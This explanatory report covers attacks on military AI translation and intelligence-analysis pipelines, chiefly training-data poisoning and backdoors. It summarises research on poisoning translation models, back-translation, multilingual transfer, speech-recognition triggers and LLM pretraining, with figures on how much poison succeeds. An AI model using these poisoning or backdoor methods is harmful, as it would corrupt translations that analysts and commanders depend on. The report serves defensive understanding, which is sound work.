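# Misleading Military AI: Attacks on Translation and Intelligence-Analysis Systems, and the Defences

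## What do armed forces use AI translation and analysis for, and how does it work?

Armed forces and intelligence agencies collect more foreign-language speech and text than their linguists can process. They use artificial intelligence (AI) to translate, sort, search and summarise this material, and commanders act partly on the results. An adversary therefore has reason to make the software err. Researchers in adversarial machine learning, the field that studies attacks on AI models, have described several ways to do that: corrupting the data a model learns from, crafting inputs that cause errors, speaking or writing in forms that the model handles badly, and planting documents where a search will find them. Most of their experiments used civilian systems, so the results alone do not support conclusions about military ones.

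Two kinds of model do most of the translating. A neural machine translation (NMT) system is a neural network that learns from sentences paired with their translations, and it only translates. A large language model (LLM), such as those behind ChatGPT and Gemini, generates text of any kind, and can translate, summarise or answer questions when a user instructs it to.

### One message through the chain

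The table follows an imaginary intercept from the antenna to the commander. In fifteen seconds of Arabic speech, one man tells another that the landing is on Thursday night and that Salim should bring the fuel. Real systems order the stages differently and merge some of them.

| Stage | What it passes on | What it discards |
|---|---|---|
| Language identification | The label "Arabic" and a confidence score | Often the dialect, and any words from a second language |
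| Speech recognition (character recognition, for a photographed page) | The most probable string of Arabic words | Tone, hesitation, background sounds, the runner-up words |
| Translation | One English sentence | The other possible readings |
| Sorting and name extraction | A priority score; "Salim" as a person, "Thursday night" as a time | In practice, any message with a score too low for anyone to open |
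| Search | A ranked list of messages that match an analyst's query | Whatever stands too far down the list |
| LLM summary | A paragraph drawn from many messages | Exact wording, most doubts, sometimes the link from a claim to its source |
| Analyst | A judgement, with a degree of confidence | Material that seems irrelevant or unreliable |
| Report | A few sentences for a commander | Nearly all of the route by which they came about |

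Much of this loss is intentional, since commanders shouldn't have to listen to the recordings themselves. But each stage works only from the output of the one before it. Arabic has different words for the landing of an aircraft and the landing of boats, according to *The False Hope of AI for Warzone Language Needs*, a critique from the Foreign Policy Research Institute, an American think tank. A listener who knew Arabic would know which to expect. The English sentence has only "landing", so an analyst who reads nothing else can't tell that anything is missing. Errors also accumulate. If five stages in a row each handle 95 per cent of messages correctly, and their errors are independent, about 77 per cent of messages come through intact.

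The first errors come from noise and accents. The Foreign Policy Research Institute cites a study in which speech recognisers were 2 to 12 percentage points less accurate on other accents than on General American. It also reports that recognition of Mandarin tones fell from about 95 per cent for isolated tones to 80 per cent in continuous speech. Intelligence agencies have had the same problem. In leaked newsletters (2015), staff at the NSA, the US signals-intelligence agency, described Spanish-language analysts who searched automatic transcripts for keywords and used software to recognise the speaker, the speaker's sex and the language. Spanish was the agency's most mature language for this, but noisy VHF radio seriously degraded the results, according to another NSA newsletter. Even so, a new user in Texas found an unreported recording of a drug-trafficking target the morning after his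 training.

The newsletters also show the agency's early interest in using software to sort intercepts. One NSA article described a feature, then under development, that would predict from analysts' past behaviour which intercepts might interest them. Such a filter also determines which intercepts go unread, and it reproduces the habits of the people whose choices it learned from. By 2008, The Intercept (2015) reported from the Snowden documents, the agency was also hosting a tool that monitored news broadcasts in six languages, transcribed the speech and machine-translated the transcripts into English. The technology has changed almost entirely since then, but these documents remain some of the most detailed public evidence of how transcription, translation and sorting fit together inside an intelligence agency.

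LLM summaries, the newest step in the process, can add information as well as leave it out. MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy* reports a hypothetical case that Garrett Lee of the software company Broadcom described at a conference in November 2026. In it, an AI system with access to maintenance schedules, supply data and deployment plans identifies the units most likely to be in difficulty, although no single document contains that assessment. Lee was concerned about secrecy, but the same ability also makes summaries harder for analysts to check, because an assessment of this kind has no single source to go back to. If the source material is in a foreign language, the analyst may also be unable to read it, and military linguists are in short supply.

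### How a translation model learns

An NMT system treats translation as a matter of probability. Call the source sentence x and a possible translation y. The network gives y a probability, P(y | x), and builds it up one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time:

P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | y₁, x) × … × P(yₙ | y₁, …, yₙ₋₁, x)

Each factor is the probability of the next token, given the source sentence and the tokens already written. The network's encoder turns the source sentence into lists of numbers that represent each token in its context. Its decoder reweighs those numbers at each step and assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. After "The landing is on", it might give "Thursday" 0.95 and "Tuesday" 0.02.

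The network learns these probabilities from parallel data, which consists of sentences paired with their translations. Developers gather these pairs, often millions of them, from sources such as parliamentary records, subtitles and multilingual websites. At each position in each training sentence, an algorithm compares the network's probabilities with the token in the reference translation and adjusts the network's internal weights to make that token slightly more likely. The aim is to find the weights that maximise the sum of log P(y | x) over all the pairs. This procedure does not check whether the translations are correct. The network learns to produce "Thursday" for the Arabic word because the two often appear together in the training pairs, and it would learn to produce "Tuesday" if that word appeared there instead.

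When the system is in use, it has no reference translation to work from. The decoder picks likely tokens one at a time, often keeping several candidate sentences, and returns the one that scores best. The result tends to be fluent even when it is wrong, which makes errors harder to spot. Google Translate moved to this method in 2016. The method has largely replaced older ones, which were built first on hand-written grammar rules and later on statistics.

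Parallel data, meaning text paired with its translation, is plentiful for English and French but scarce for many languages that matter to armed forces, which specialists call low-resource languages. Swahili has about 200 million speakers and the Pentagon counts it as a strategic language, yet the Foreign Policy Research Institute judges its training data insufficient. Developers add to scarce data by back-translation. To improve a Swahili-to-English system, they take ordinary English text that has no translation, run it through an English-to-Swahili system, and add the resulting pairs to the training set. The Swahili side is rough, but the English side is real text, so the decoder still learns from well-formed English. However, the system also learns from Swahili text that no translator has looked at.

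Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller, chosen set of data. It shifts the model's probabilities for the words that matter to one user. A US Army officer gives the example of "fires", which in military English means a warfighting function but which ordinary translation tools often render as burning. A few thousand sentences that use the word in its military sense can correct that, because a small set of data has a large influence at this stage, whoever chose it.

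### How an LLM translates and answers from documents

An LLM learns mainly by predicting the next token in a very large amount of general text, and its developers then train it further to follow instructions. To translate, it receives an instruction ("translate this into English") followed by the foreign text, x, and continues the sequence with a translation, y. It computes the probability P(y | instruction, x) token by token, as in NMT. Research presented at *Machine Translation Summit (2025)* found that, during translation, different layers of the network specialise in different parts of the prompt, such as the tags that name the languages.

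LLMs differ greatly from NMT systems in practice. A user can ask an LLM for a particular tone, supply a glossary, or have it translate and summarise in one step, which leaves no full translation to compare with the original. LLMs also maintain a natural voice over long texts better than NMT systems do. But an LLM receives the user's instructions and the foreign text as one stream of tokens, and has to infer from context which is which. A conventional NMT system has no instructions to follow beyond its fixed task.

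Neither kind of model can use yesterday's intercepts unless someone supplies them. Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) can do this without retraining the model. Software first splits a collection of documents into passages and converts each passage into a list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar numbers. It converts a user's question in the same way, selects the few passages whose numbers are closest to the question's, and puts them before the question in the prompt. The LLM then answers using these passages. A new document can change the answers as soon as it enters the collection, and it only needs to resemble the question closely enough to be selected.

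### Uses where a mistake is likely to surface

The clearest example of the Pentagon buying translation software is a contract its Chief Digital and AI Office awarded to LILT, a San Francisco company. The contract is to expand a platform that translates text, video and audio into and out of English for the Army, Navy and Air Force. LILT described the first results in a release through PR Newswire. They came from an Army institute that teaches officers from Latin America and the Caribbean in Spanish. The institute used to need a year to translate the materials for its eleven-month staff course, but in 2025 it took a few weeks. One course director claims in the release, without any measurement to support it, that students now get a "100% accurate understanding" of the material.

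The release also lists "direct action missions", the military term for short raids and strikes, among the platform's uses, but gives no example. DefenseScoop's *CDAO invests in AI-enabled translation for military-wide use* reports that the release left out the contract's value and that a Pentagon spokesperson did not answer questions. In its sales material, LILT also markets its software to analysts of open sources for translating social media and forums in bulk, but this is not evidence that an intelligence agency has bought it for that purpose.

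Conversation is the other everyday use. US soldiers tried a phone translation app with Angolan military medics in September 2025 and also used it in a joint press conference, according to Simkins (2025) in *Soldiers stress-test translator tech to bridge allied language gaps*. The Army has built its own speech translator, ULTRA, which translates spoken military jargon into other languages and needs no network. The U.S. Army's *Army researchers partner with Navy to provide expeditionary AI translation tool* (2026) announced a one-year project to produce a naval version, ULTRA-MAR, for tasks such as talking to other ships from the bridge. In March 2026 that version was still a planned prototype. The announcement doesn't give error rates or list the languages.

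The material at NATO headquarters is more sensitive, but people oversee its translation. The Foreign Policy Research Institute reports that the alliance introduced AI translation between English and French in September 2023. At the end of that month, however, NATO (2023) described its translators as still preparing to deploy neural machine translation. They planned to train it on NATO's own syntax and terminology and have human translators verify the output. The translation service works for the Secretary General and the North Atlantic Council, the alliance's main decision-making body. Its staff include people who evaluate translation quality, according to a NATO job advertisement, *Lead, Translation Quality Assurance (2 posts)*.

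In all these cases, someone can notice a bad translation. An instructor knows the subject of the course, a medic can ask again, and a reviser has both texts. The Foreign Policy Research Institute, which is otherwise harshly critical of military AI translation, accepts it for low-stakes work largely because mistakes there do little damage. Mistakes in a translated intercept are harder to notice because nobody can ask the speaker what he meant.

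### Uses in intelligence and command

The Pentagon's general-purpose LLM service, GenAI.mil, opened in December 2025 with a version of Google's Gemini, and added versions of ChatGPT and Grok on 31 August 2026. It is cleared for controlled unclassified information, which is sensitive but not secret, according to Lopez's *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options*. Use has grown fast. Fortune (2026) reported 1.7 million users in a workforce of about 3 million at the start of September, and later that month Graham (2026) reported more than 2 million in one week. The service offers RAG over documents that users upload, and they had uploaded 6.9 million by May, according to CDO Magazine (2026). It also offers "web grounding", which lets the model draw on pages from the internet. Most of this work is administrative. DefenseScoop's *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise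 genAI portal* lists planning, policy, logistics and administration as the purposes of the ChatGPT version. Programmes announced in May will run on classified networks, according to SOAA's *Despite Early Missteps, GenAI.mil Could Be a Force Multiplier*.

The Maven Smart System is closer to combat. Palantir, a data company, built it to show many streams of intelligence on one map and to manage the steps from detecting a target to striking it. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, the fullest public description, from the Washington think tank CSIS, lists drone video, radar, signals intelligence and documents among its kinds of data, and counts 179 separate sources in the Middle East command's version in 2024. The system had about 50,000 users in January 2026 and more than 100,000 in September, according to a Pentagon official cited in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart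 System* (Harper, 2026). The growth came with Operation Epic Fury, the American campaign against Iran, in which the system helped US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days.

Maven is best known for identifying vehicles in images, but officials say it also processes about 6 million pages of text a day. Terrill (2026), *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*, reports that figure without a breakdown by language or type. One of Maven's LLM tools analyses documents that users upload, and another provides interactive assistants with access to the organisation's information. During the Iran campaign, the US Transportation Command built a tool in Maven that collected incoming State Department cables and summarised those likely to affect its movements. The Vanguard USA's *Transcom built about 33 AI apps in Iran war, official says* reports this second-hand, from an interview with a single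 official. NATO commands have their own document tool, FELIX, on a closed network at 27 sites. Its maker, CGI, says it processes a document in 27 seconds, compared with 5 to 10 minutes before.

None of these accounts establishes that Maven translates intercepts. CSIS does not mention translation, and the U.S. Army's description focuses on imagery and full-motion video. Signals intelligence may already have been translated, by people or by machines elsewhere, before it reaches the platform. A translation error would then look like any other English text.

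Use elsewhere is mostly secret. When the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a civil-rights group, requested the NSA's records on AI, it could write only that the agency "may" use such tools to process intercepted calls and text and to select new targets (ACLU, 2024). The ACLU of Florida says the agency uses AI to "augment human language processing" but adds that little more is known. Which calls the NSA transcribes, and how often, was a closely kept secret when The Intercept (2015) asked, and no public source has revealed this since. Outsiders also lack the figures most important for judging an attack: error rates by language, the share of machine translations that a linguist checks, and the results of any hostile testing.

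### What an attacker might want, and from what position

An attacker's most precise aim is to cause one chosen error, such as changing Thursday to Tuesday or dropping Salim from a list of names, while keeping the rest of the output correct. Researchers measure this with the attack success rate, the share of test inputs that produce the attacker's intended wrong output. The error is useful only while nobody notices it, so the attacker also wants the system to perform as well as before on ordinary inputs.

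General degradation is a cruder attack that makes output worse across a whole language or radio network without controlling what the mistakes are. This mainly gains the attacker time, because the few people who can read the originals have to do the work. Routine quality tests have a fair chance of detecting the attack. An attacker who instead wants to destroy trust needs the victim to discover the tampering. Analysts who find one serious error may disregard correct translations along with false ones, and a credible rumour of tampering might be nearly as effective as actual tampering.

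An attacker can target a model during training or while it is in use. Data poisoning means placing corrupted material in the training data. It can plant a backdoor, which is behaviour that stays hidden until a particular word or pattern, called the trigger, appears in the input. Prompt injection and adversarial examples work during use and leave the model itself unchanged. Prompt injection is text inside a document that an LLM follows as if its user had written it. An adversarial example is an input altered, often slightly, so that a model gets it wrong. ExecutiveGov, a trade publication, lists prompt injection and the data that developers use to train and fine-tune models among the likely routes into Pentagon AI.

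Some systems have no clear boundary between training and use. A document planted in a RAG collection may have no effect for months, until a question retrieves it. LILT's software "learns as it is used", according to one Army user, so users' corrections become training data. This is convenient for the institute in Georgia, but at least in principle it could also give someone another way to introduce errors.

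How much the attacker knows about the system matters as much as the timing. In a white-box attack, he has the model's internal weights, so he can calculate which small change to any input would make a chosen wrong output most probable. In a black-box attack, he cannot see the internals and usually works by sending inputs and studying the outputs. Many laboratory experiments allow thousands of such queries, but an intelligence agency's adversary has less access. He can easily supply input by broadcasting it or putting it online, but the translation appears on a closed network where he cannot read it, and he may never learn whether the attack worked.

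An attacker can, however, practise on public models related to the military ones. GenAI.mil runs adapted versions of commercial models, and anyone can query the public versions. According to CSIS, Maven's LLM functions ran on Anthropic's Claude up to the time of its account, when a dispute with the Pentagon had put Claude's future there in doubt and the successor was still unclear. An attack that works on a public model may also work on its military version, depending on how much the two still share, which the Pentagon has not published. ULTRA runs offline, so an attacker can't reach it through a network. But troops carry the software into the field, and anyone who captured a device might be able to extract the model and study it.

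## How can poisoned training data make a system mistranslate chosen words?

A translation network learns the pairings in its training data whether or not they are correct, so anyone who can add sentence pairs to that data can add a false translation. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *A Targeted Attack on Black-Box Neural Machine Translation with Parallel Data Poisoning*, planted one in a German-to-English system. The system translated a German question about what the EU was doing to help refugees in Turkey as a question about what it was doing to stop them. The error occurred only when "help" and "refugees" appeared together, so the system still correctly translated a sentence about refugees' human rights and another about helping immigrants.

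That combination is the trigger, and the hidden behaviour it sets off is the backdoor. In many backdoor experiments, the attacker must insert a strange word or symbol into the input at the right moment. Here the trigger is an ordinary phrase that other people write, so the attacker has nothing more to do once the system is in use. Routine testing is unlikely to reveal the backdoor, because few test sentences contain the phrase and the system translates the rest as before.

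### How false pairs get into the data

Xu and colleagues assumed a weak attacker who knows nothing about the system's design and can't touch its training data directly, but can publish web pages. Developers of large NMT systems gather much of their parallel data from such pages automatically. A crawler downloads pages that exist in two languages, and software matches up the documents and then the sentences. A filter then discards pairs that look like poor translations, but no step checks for malicious ones.

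A false pair therefore gets through most easily if it is otherwise a good translation. The team took genuine pairs containing "help refugees", left the German unchanged and replaced "help" with "stop" in the English, so the rest of each pair still matched.

To find out how many such pairs would survive, the team downloaded 48 news articles in German and English from the UN refugee agency's website and inserted poisoned pairs into the copies. They then ran the pages through Bitextor, the software behind ParaCrawl, one of the largest public collections of parallel data, with a strict quality filter. Bitextor extracted 35.2 per cent of the poisoned pairs, compared with 42.3 per cent of clean pairs inserted in the same way. Sentence length made more difference than the poison. Among the poisoned pairs, 47.9 per cent of those with 20 to 30 English words got through, but only 17.3 per cent of those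 with 50 or more.

These pages never went online. The team assumed that a crawler would find and archive them. That is plausible, since Common Crawl, a web archive that many developers use, often includes blogs. A real attacker would also have to publish the pages before the developer next collected data, without knowing when that would be. The danger this attack poses to a military translator depends on how much crawled text its supplier used.

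### Why rare terms are easier targets

For most of their experiments, Xu and colleagues trained translators from scratch on about 197,000 German–English pairs from transcribed talks, and added between two and several thousand poisoned pairs. Sixteen were enough to produce "stop refugees" in more than 60 per cent of the test sentences that contained the trigger. A second attack, which turned "immigrants" into "illegal immigrants", needed somewhat more poisoned pairs, and its success rate rose more than fivefold when their number doubled from 16 to 32.

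The team measured translation quality with BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for how closely a system's wording matches human reference translations. The score on ordinary sentences hardly changed, however much poison they added. It rose on sentences about immigrants, because the poisoned pairs were good training examples on that subject apart from one word. A developer testing the new data would therefore have seen an improvement.

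But these high success rates came from training data that contained no correct translation of the trigger. The team had removed 33 correct examples for "immigrants", and the data never contained any for "help refugees". When the training data includes both correct and false translations of a phrase, they compete, which Xu and colleagues call a translation collision.

A simplified calculation shows what to expect from one. Suppose a phrase occurs in n꜀ clean pairs and nₚ poisoned pairs, that nothing else distinguishes them, and that the model gives the false translation a probability q. Training looks for the value of q that maximises

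n꜀ × log(1 − q) + nₚ × log q

The maximum is at q = nₚ / (nₚ + n꜀), the poisoned share of the examples of that phrase. The millions of other sentences drop out of the sum. A decoder that always chose the likelier translation would therefore mistranslate the phrase only if the poisoned pairs outnumbered the clean ones.

Real networks follow this rule loosely. With 16 correct examples of "immigrants" in the data, the attacker needed about twice as many poisoned pairs as before to reach 80 per cent success. But when the team used equal numbers of clean and poisoned pairs, the attack worked better with 1,024 of each than with 16. So the absolute number of poisoned pairs matters as well as their ratio to clean ones.

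This makes "Thursday" a hard target, since any large collection of parallel data includes the word thousands of times with the right translation. The name of a new brigade, a new type of drone or a village that was never in the news before the war is a much easier target. An adversary can also invent a code name, plant false translations of it and start using it months later, which the attacker in these experiments could not do. No published experiment has tried this, but the results on rare terms imply that it would work.

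An attacker who can't corrupt the translation of a common word on its own may still be able to corrupt it within a rarer phrase. "Help" and "refugees" are both frequent, for example, but the phrase "help refugees" never occurred in the training talks.

The choice of false wording seems to matter less. The team attacked ten names, among them Aristotle and the *New York Times*, with 32 poisoned pairs each, adding "fraud" to the people and the address of a malicious website to the organisations. The attacks generally worked. The team could add flattering adjectives to "immigrants" as easily as insulting ones, though words that were rare in the training data tended to work better, because the system had learned them mostly from the poisoned pairs. Of three network designs, the Transformer, which most current systems use, translated best but was also the easiest to poison.

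### From 200,000 pairs to 30 million

Commercial systems learn from far more than 200,000 pairs, so Xu and colleagues used 29.6 million pairs to rebuild the German-to-English system that had won a leading translation competition in 2019, and attacked the word "immigrants" again. The shares in the table come from simple division.

| Poisoned pairs | Share of training data | Attack success rate | BLEU (40.7 without poison) |
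|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 0.0017% | 0.9% | 40.4 |
| 1,024 | 0.0035% | 15.6% | 40.7 |
| 2,048 | 0.0069% | 53.0% | 40.8 |
| 4,096 | 0.014% | 87.3% | 40.8 |
| 8,192 | 0.028% | 96.4% | 40.6 |

The paper is inconsistent about how much poison this took. The abstract reports a success rate of over 50 per cent from poisoning 0.006 per cent of the data, but the introduction gives the amount as 0.1 per cent. The detailed results fit the abstract. Poisoning 0.1 per cent would take nearly 30,000 pairs, more than three times the largest number the team tried.

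Small percentages also understate the work involved. In 30 million pairs, 0.006 per cent is 1,800 pairs, all of which someone has to write and publish. If about 35 per cent survive the mining software, as in the test with the refugee agency's pages, an attacker has to plant about 5,800 pairs to get 2,048 into the training data. That would be tedious for one person but easy for a state. One page can hold many pairs, and the team estimated that 4,096 might take dozens of pages.

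The percentage also does not show why one attack is harder than another. Sixteen pairs in 197,000 and 2,048 pairs in 29.6 million are nearly the same share, but the second attack took 128 times as many pairs. One likely reason is that the large collection contained 6,356 correct examples of "immigrants", whereas the small one had none of "help refugees". An attacker targeting a term absent from the large collection might need far fewer than 2,048 pairs, but the team did not test a rare term at that scale.

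By the simple calculation above, 2,048 false examples against 6,356 correct ones should have failed, but they succeeded about half the time. This may be partly because the team drew the poisoned pairs and the test sentences from the same pool, so the poison probably resembled the test sentences more closely than it would resemble the texts a user translates.

### What happens when the user trains the model further

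Most users fine-tune an existing translation model on their own material rather than train one from scratch, and fine-tuning removes most of the poison's effect. Xu and colleagues poisoned a model during its first training with up to 8,192 false pairs about immigrants, then fine-tuned it on about 361,000 unpoisoned pairs of news commentary. Afterwards, the attack's average success rate never exceeded 3 per cent and was usually close to zero.

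That peak came when the fine-tuning data included eight correct examples of "immigrants". With fewer, the model often failed to produce the word, with or without "illegal", because it had largely forgotten it. With 16 or more, the model usually translated the word correctly.

The result is encouraging but has limits. The 3 per cent is an average over all levels of poisoning from 2 pairs upwards, so more of the backdoor may have survived at the highest levels. The team tested the effect on only one trigger. Their attacker also did nothing to make the backdoor last, whereas earlier researchers, working on text classifiers, had adjusted a model's weights so that a backdoor would survive fine-tuning.

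The same forgetting harms the user if the poison is in the fine-tuning data. The team took the published version of the competition winner, which had been trained on tens of millions of pairs, and fine-tuned it on the transcribed talks with 32 false pairs mixed in. The attack then succeeded nearly 80 per cent of the time. Extra correct examples gave less protection when they were in the earlier training data than when they were mixed in with the poison.

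Very few false sentences are needed to do harm among the few thousand that teach an armed force's translation system the military sense of "fires". An outsider would find it hard to reach such a collection, but a contractor who compiles it, or an infiltrator on the contractor's staff, could do so easily.

### Poison that the developer translates himself

An attacker can also exploit back-translation, which requires poisoning text in only one language. To train a German-to-English system, developers back-translate ordinary English text into German. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Putting words into the system's mouth*, poisoned the English text.

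Suppose the attacker publishes English sentences about "reprobate Albert Einstein", and the developer's software translates them into German to make training pairs. If the software translates every word, the pairs are correct and the system learns nothing false about Einstein from them. But translation systems often drop words. If the developer's software leaves out "reprobate", it produces a false pair, with plain "Albert Einstein" in the German and the insult still in the English. From this pair the system learns to add "reprobate" where the German has no insult.

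The team checked how common such omissions are by giving two commercial translation services one sentence about "reprobate Albert Einstein", winner of the Nobel Prize, in three languages each. Only one of the six translations contained any trace of "reprobate", and it applied the word to the prize.

They then compared two methods. The simple one inserts the unwanted word into many English sentences without checking how they translate. The selective one first runs each sentence through a translator and keeps it only if the word is missing from the translation. Few sentences pass, so a language model writes new ones around the fragments that did, and the attacker tests those too. The team trained their translators on about 200,000 German–English sentence pairs and 200,000 English sentences, to which they added 1,024 poisoned ones.

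| Target | Added word | Sentences that lose the word by chance | Success, simple method | Success, selective method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Albert Einstein | dopey | 6.8% | 68.8% | 50.4% |
| Van Gogh | madman | 19.4% | 91.8% | 92.9% |
| cigarette | wholesome | 1.7% | 55.6% | 53.5% |
| earth | flat | 3.1% | 2.6% | 40.1% |

The extra effort gained little or nothing for three of the four targets, and the simple method did clearly better for Einstein. Wang and colleagues suggest that the simple method works because the decoder is repeatedly trained on "dopey Albert Einstein" in English and learns it as a natural phrase, even when the German side contains the insult. For a rare name, 1,024 repetitions are enough to produce this effect.

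"Earth" is harder to attack because the poisoned examples collide with correct ones in the clean data. The word occurs 342 times there and "flat" 293 times, compared with 21 occurrences of "Albert Einstein" and one of "dopey". Only pairs with the word missing on the German side could overcome so many correct examples. Selection also helps when the attacker can add only a few poisoned sentences. With 64 sentences, the simple method succeeded less than 10 per cent of the time for every target.

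The selective method's advantage grew with more training data. When the team trained on 5 million pairs and 5 million English sentences, 1,024 sentences of the simple kind made the system call Einstein "dopey" in only 0.7 per cent of cases. The selective method reached 43 per cent in one run, even though the team had given the clean pairs eight times their usual weight as a defence. The attacker did not need the developer's own translator to select sentences, because selecting them with Google Translate worked nearly as well.

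Wang and colleagues expect low-resource languages to be more exposed, because developers who have little text tend to use all of it, wherever it comes from. They did not test a real low-resource language, but simulated one by withholding most of the German data. The risk also depends on the direction of translation. A system that translates from Swahili into English needs extra English text, which is plentiful enough for a careful developer to use only trusted sources. There are far fewer sources for the extra Swahili text needed to translate in the other direction. On this reasoning, back-translation poisoning is a greater risk for soldiers who use machine translation to address a local population than for analysts who read intercepts translated into English.

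### From one language to another

Many translators now handle dozens of languages in a single network. This helps languages with little training data, because they share words and internal weights with languages that have plenty. Poisoned data in one language pair can affect other pairs in the same way. In *Backdoor Attacks on Multilingual Machine Translation*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2024) trained a system on English and five Asian languages. They placed false pairs only in the Malay–Javanese data, left the 54 million Indonesian–English pairs untouched, and then tested translation from Indonesian into English.

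With 1,024 poisoned pairs, the chosen error appeared in 13 to 20 per cent of the Indonesian test sentences, depending on how the team built the pairs. The team describes this as less than 0.01 per cent poison in a low-resource language pair. That figure is correct only as a share of the whole training set of nearly 99 million pairs. The poison was about 0.24 per cent of the 430,000 Malay–Javanese pairs.

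The attack works because Malay and Indonesian share many words. A label marks the language of the input, but from enough false pairs the network can learn to link the error to the word itself, regardless of the label. "Tua" means "old" in both languages. One of the team's attacks used Malay–Javanese pairs that matched "tua" with the English word "new", and was meant to make the system mistranslate the word in Indonesian too.

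Collisions limited the damage here as well. In a larger test with 4,096 poisoned pairs, attacks on nouns that exist in Indonesian but not in Malay succeeded most often, about 32 per cent of the time in Indonesian-to-English translation. Attacks on nouns that the two languages share succeeded 19 per cent of the time. Attempts to change a digit, for example from 13 to 73, succeeded only 3 per cent of the time, and attempts at changes such as 4 to 4,000 almost never did. Numbers look the same in all these languages, so the network has learned to copy them from many correct examples. The attack is therefore a weak way to falsify times, map references or quantities of fuel, though within the poisoned Malay–Javanese pair a changed digit got through 36 per cent of the time.

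Poison in a different script spread much less widely. When the team poisoned Tamil–Javanese pairs with triggers in Tamil script, the error appeared in about 62 per cent of translations from Tamil into English. It was rare from English into Javanese and from Javanese into Indonesian, and never appeared from English into Indonesian. Arabic, Persian, Urdu and Pashto are written in variants of one script and share many words, so poison might pass between them in a system that learns them together. This is a guess based on the Malay results, which came from a network with six languages. Wang and colleagues also concede that Malay–Javanese is not especially short of data compared with truly scarce languages.

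The poisoning is hard to detect because few developers can read Javanese, and the automatic filters the team tried removed little of the less conspicuous poisoned data. Two native speakers each rated 50 translations from the poisoned and clean systems and gave both systems nearly the same marks.

### False words before translation begins

Speech recognition transcribes an intercepted conversation before it is translated, so even a perfect translator would carry over a false word in the transcript. In *GhostWord*, Nafez, Kiani Feriz and colleagues (2026) poisoned the training data of speech recognisers so that a quiet burst of noise, about 0.4 seconds long, makes them replace whatever word it covers with one the attacker chose, leaving the rest of the transcript intact. In one example, "denied" becomes "allowed". The attack succeeded 89.3 per cent of the time on average across four recognisers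 and two languages, English and Lithuanian.

The attacker has to add the noise to the recording. This is awkward when attacking a stranger's telephone, but a speaker who expects the enemy to listen could in principle play the noise over his own words. The main tests inserted the noise digitally. The team also report success with a loudspeaker in a room, but that setting lacks the static and heavy compression of a military radio.

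In *You Are the Trigger* (2026), the trigger is a person's voice. The researchers relabel recordings of one speaker in the training data. In one version, the false transcripts keep most of the speaker's words but reverse the meaning, such as by changing "didn't" to "did" or inserting "not". A commander whose voice triggered such a backdoor could speak normally on the air, but someone would first have to get recordings of him, with false transcripts, into the enemy's training data.

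### Do the results carry over to large language models?

No published experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have poisoned an LLM to make it mistranslate a chosen word. This gap is serious because armed forces are adopting LLMs quickly, and the experiments with "help refugees" and Einstein used conventional NMT systems. The nearest evidence concerns other kinds of misbehaviour.

The best-known result comes from *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), a study by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights. Each poisoned document contained a snippet of normal text, a trigger and random gibberish. After training on 250 such documents, models of every size produced gibberish when the trigger appeared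 in their input and normal text otherwise. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016 per cent of the largest model's training text. The attack failed with 100 documents.

Before this, researchers had mostly assumed that an attacker needed to poison a fixed percentage of the training data, which would make large models very hard to poison. If a fixed number of poisoned examples is enough, a model's size does not protect it. The team found the same pattern when they fine-tuned existing models to obey harmful requests after a trigger, where using a hundred times more clean data made little difference.

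Making an LLM translate "help" as "stop" may take more than the 250 documents that taught models to produce gibberish. Gibberish is easy to learn, and presumably nothing in the clean text taught the models to do anything else after the trigger. A targeted mistranslation has to be fluent and specific, and it has to displace a correct translation that the model has seen many times. Xu and colleagues needed 2,048 pairs to do that half the time for a common word. The two results are compatible because the clean data that contains the trigger is what obstructs an attack, and the amount of other clean data matters much less. Souly and colleagues leave open whether more complex behaviour needs more poisoned data.

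The team's closest test to translation was a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German after the trigger. The model continued the text in German rather than translating it. Further training on clean text slowly weakened this backdoor. The team did not test whether backdoors from the first stage of training survive the later stages that turn a raw model into an assistant, and every LLM that an armed force is likely to use has been through those later stages.

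In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) estimated how much text from comments on public web pages reaches an LLM's training data. About 3.4 per cent of the pages they sampled had comments. Text extraction preserved 71.9 per cent of the comments they inserted in a simulation, and 5.5 per cent of those passed the quality filters. Together, these figures imply that an attacker would succeed on about 0.13 per cent of pages. To place 250 documents, the attacker would have to try roughly 190,000 pages, which is feasible with automated commenting. One of the filters kept only English text, so the estimate doesn't apply to a model trained on many languages.

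The team then trained small models on text that favoured one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. The models learned the preference, which is closer to a change of meaning than gibberish is. But after ordinary instruction training on clean data, the smallest model kept about 40 per cent of the effect, and one about ten times larger kept less than 15 per cent. Xu and colleagues found a trend in the same direction for translation systems. Even the larger model is tiny by current standards, so it is uncertain how far the trend continues.

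Studies disagree on whether poisoning an LLM in one language affects its output in another. *TuBA* (2024) reports that backdoors planted during instruction training do transfer between languages. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) replaced 200 of 2,000 training examples, in either English or Chinese, with poisoned ones that inserted chosen keywords into the answers. The behaviour did not appear in the other language, even when the poisoned examples were worded more naturally. English and Chinese have different scripts and share little vocabulary, so this failure resembles the one with Tamil, but differences in the models and in the planted behaviour could equally explain it.

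A language can also serve as the trigger. *BadLingual* (2025) describes a backdoor in LLMs that activates whenever the input is in a particular language, regardless of content. The researchers tested it on classification and question answering. If the attack also worked on translation or summarization, a model could pass every test its buyers ran in English and produce wrong output only for text in the language they bought it to read.

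## How can a crafted input make a sound system fail?

Poisoning works only if false examples reach the training data. An attacker who can't arrange that can instead alter a message until an unpoisoned system gets it wrong. The altered message is called an adversarial example. Systems also make such errors by accident. In 2017, Israel arrested a Palestinian after Facebook's software translated an Arabic post meaning "good morning" as "attack them". *On Adversarial Examples for Character-Level Neural Machine Translation* (Ebrahimi, Lowd and Dou, 2018) recounts that the software had mistaken one word for another that differed by a single character.

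### Searching for a small change

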